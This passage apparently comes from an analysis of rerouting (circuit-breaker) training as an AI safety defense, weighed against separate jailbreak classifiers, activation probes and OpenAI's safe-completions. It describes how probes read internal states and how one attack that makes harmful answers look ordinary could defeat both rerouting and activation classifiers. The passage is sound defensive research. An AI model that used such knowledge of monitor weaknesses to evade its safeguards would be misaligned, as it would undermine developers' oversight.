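| Against: it may interfere with activation probes | How the two methods work | Conjecture |

The Anthropic researchers gave their untested expectations as reasons for building a monitor instead, so these reveal more about a developer's thinking than the other conjectures do. Zou and colleagues found only small losses of general ability in 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, but a large commercial model has many more abilities that could suffer. The concern about patches is easier to accept because a developer can respond to a new jailbreak by retraining a separate classifier, whereas changing a rerouted model means retesting everything else it does.

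OpenAI's access programs are hard to combine with rerouting as published, because a rerouted model can't provide an exploit to verified defenders while withholding it from everyone else. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can turn on for risky accounts. Rerouting has no such switch, though a developer could keep its low-rank adapters separate and load them only for some users. That would add a step to serving the model and require testing both versions.

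OpenAI introduced a training method called safe-completions with GPT-5. It rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, so a question about a dangerous experiment might get a general explanation without the steps. It resembles rerouting in that both focus more on the content of the answer than on the wording of the request. But a rerouted model's answer collapses into gibberish, so the user doesn't get the general explanation.

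Rerouting could make probes either less or more accurate. It changes the activations that a probe reads, so a probe trained on the original model might miss harmful states in the rerouted one. OpenAI already trains new classifiers for each model, which would probably solve much of this problem. A new probe might even detect harmful text more easily, because rerouted representations of it tend to be unusually large. OpenAI also trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail together. If it used rerouting alongside activation classifiers, both defenses would depend on the same internal states, and an attack that made a harmful answer look ordinary in those states might defeat both.
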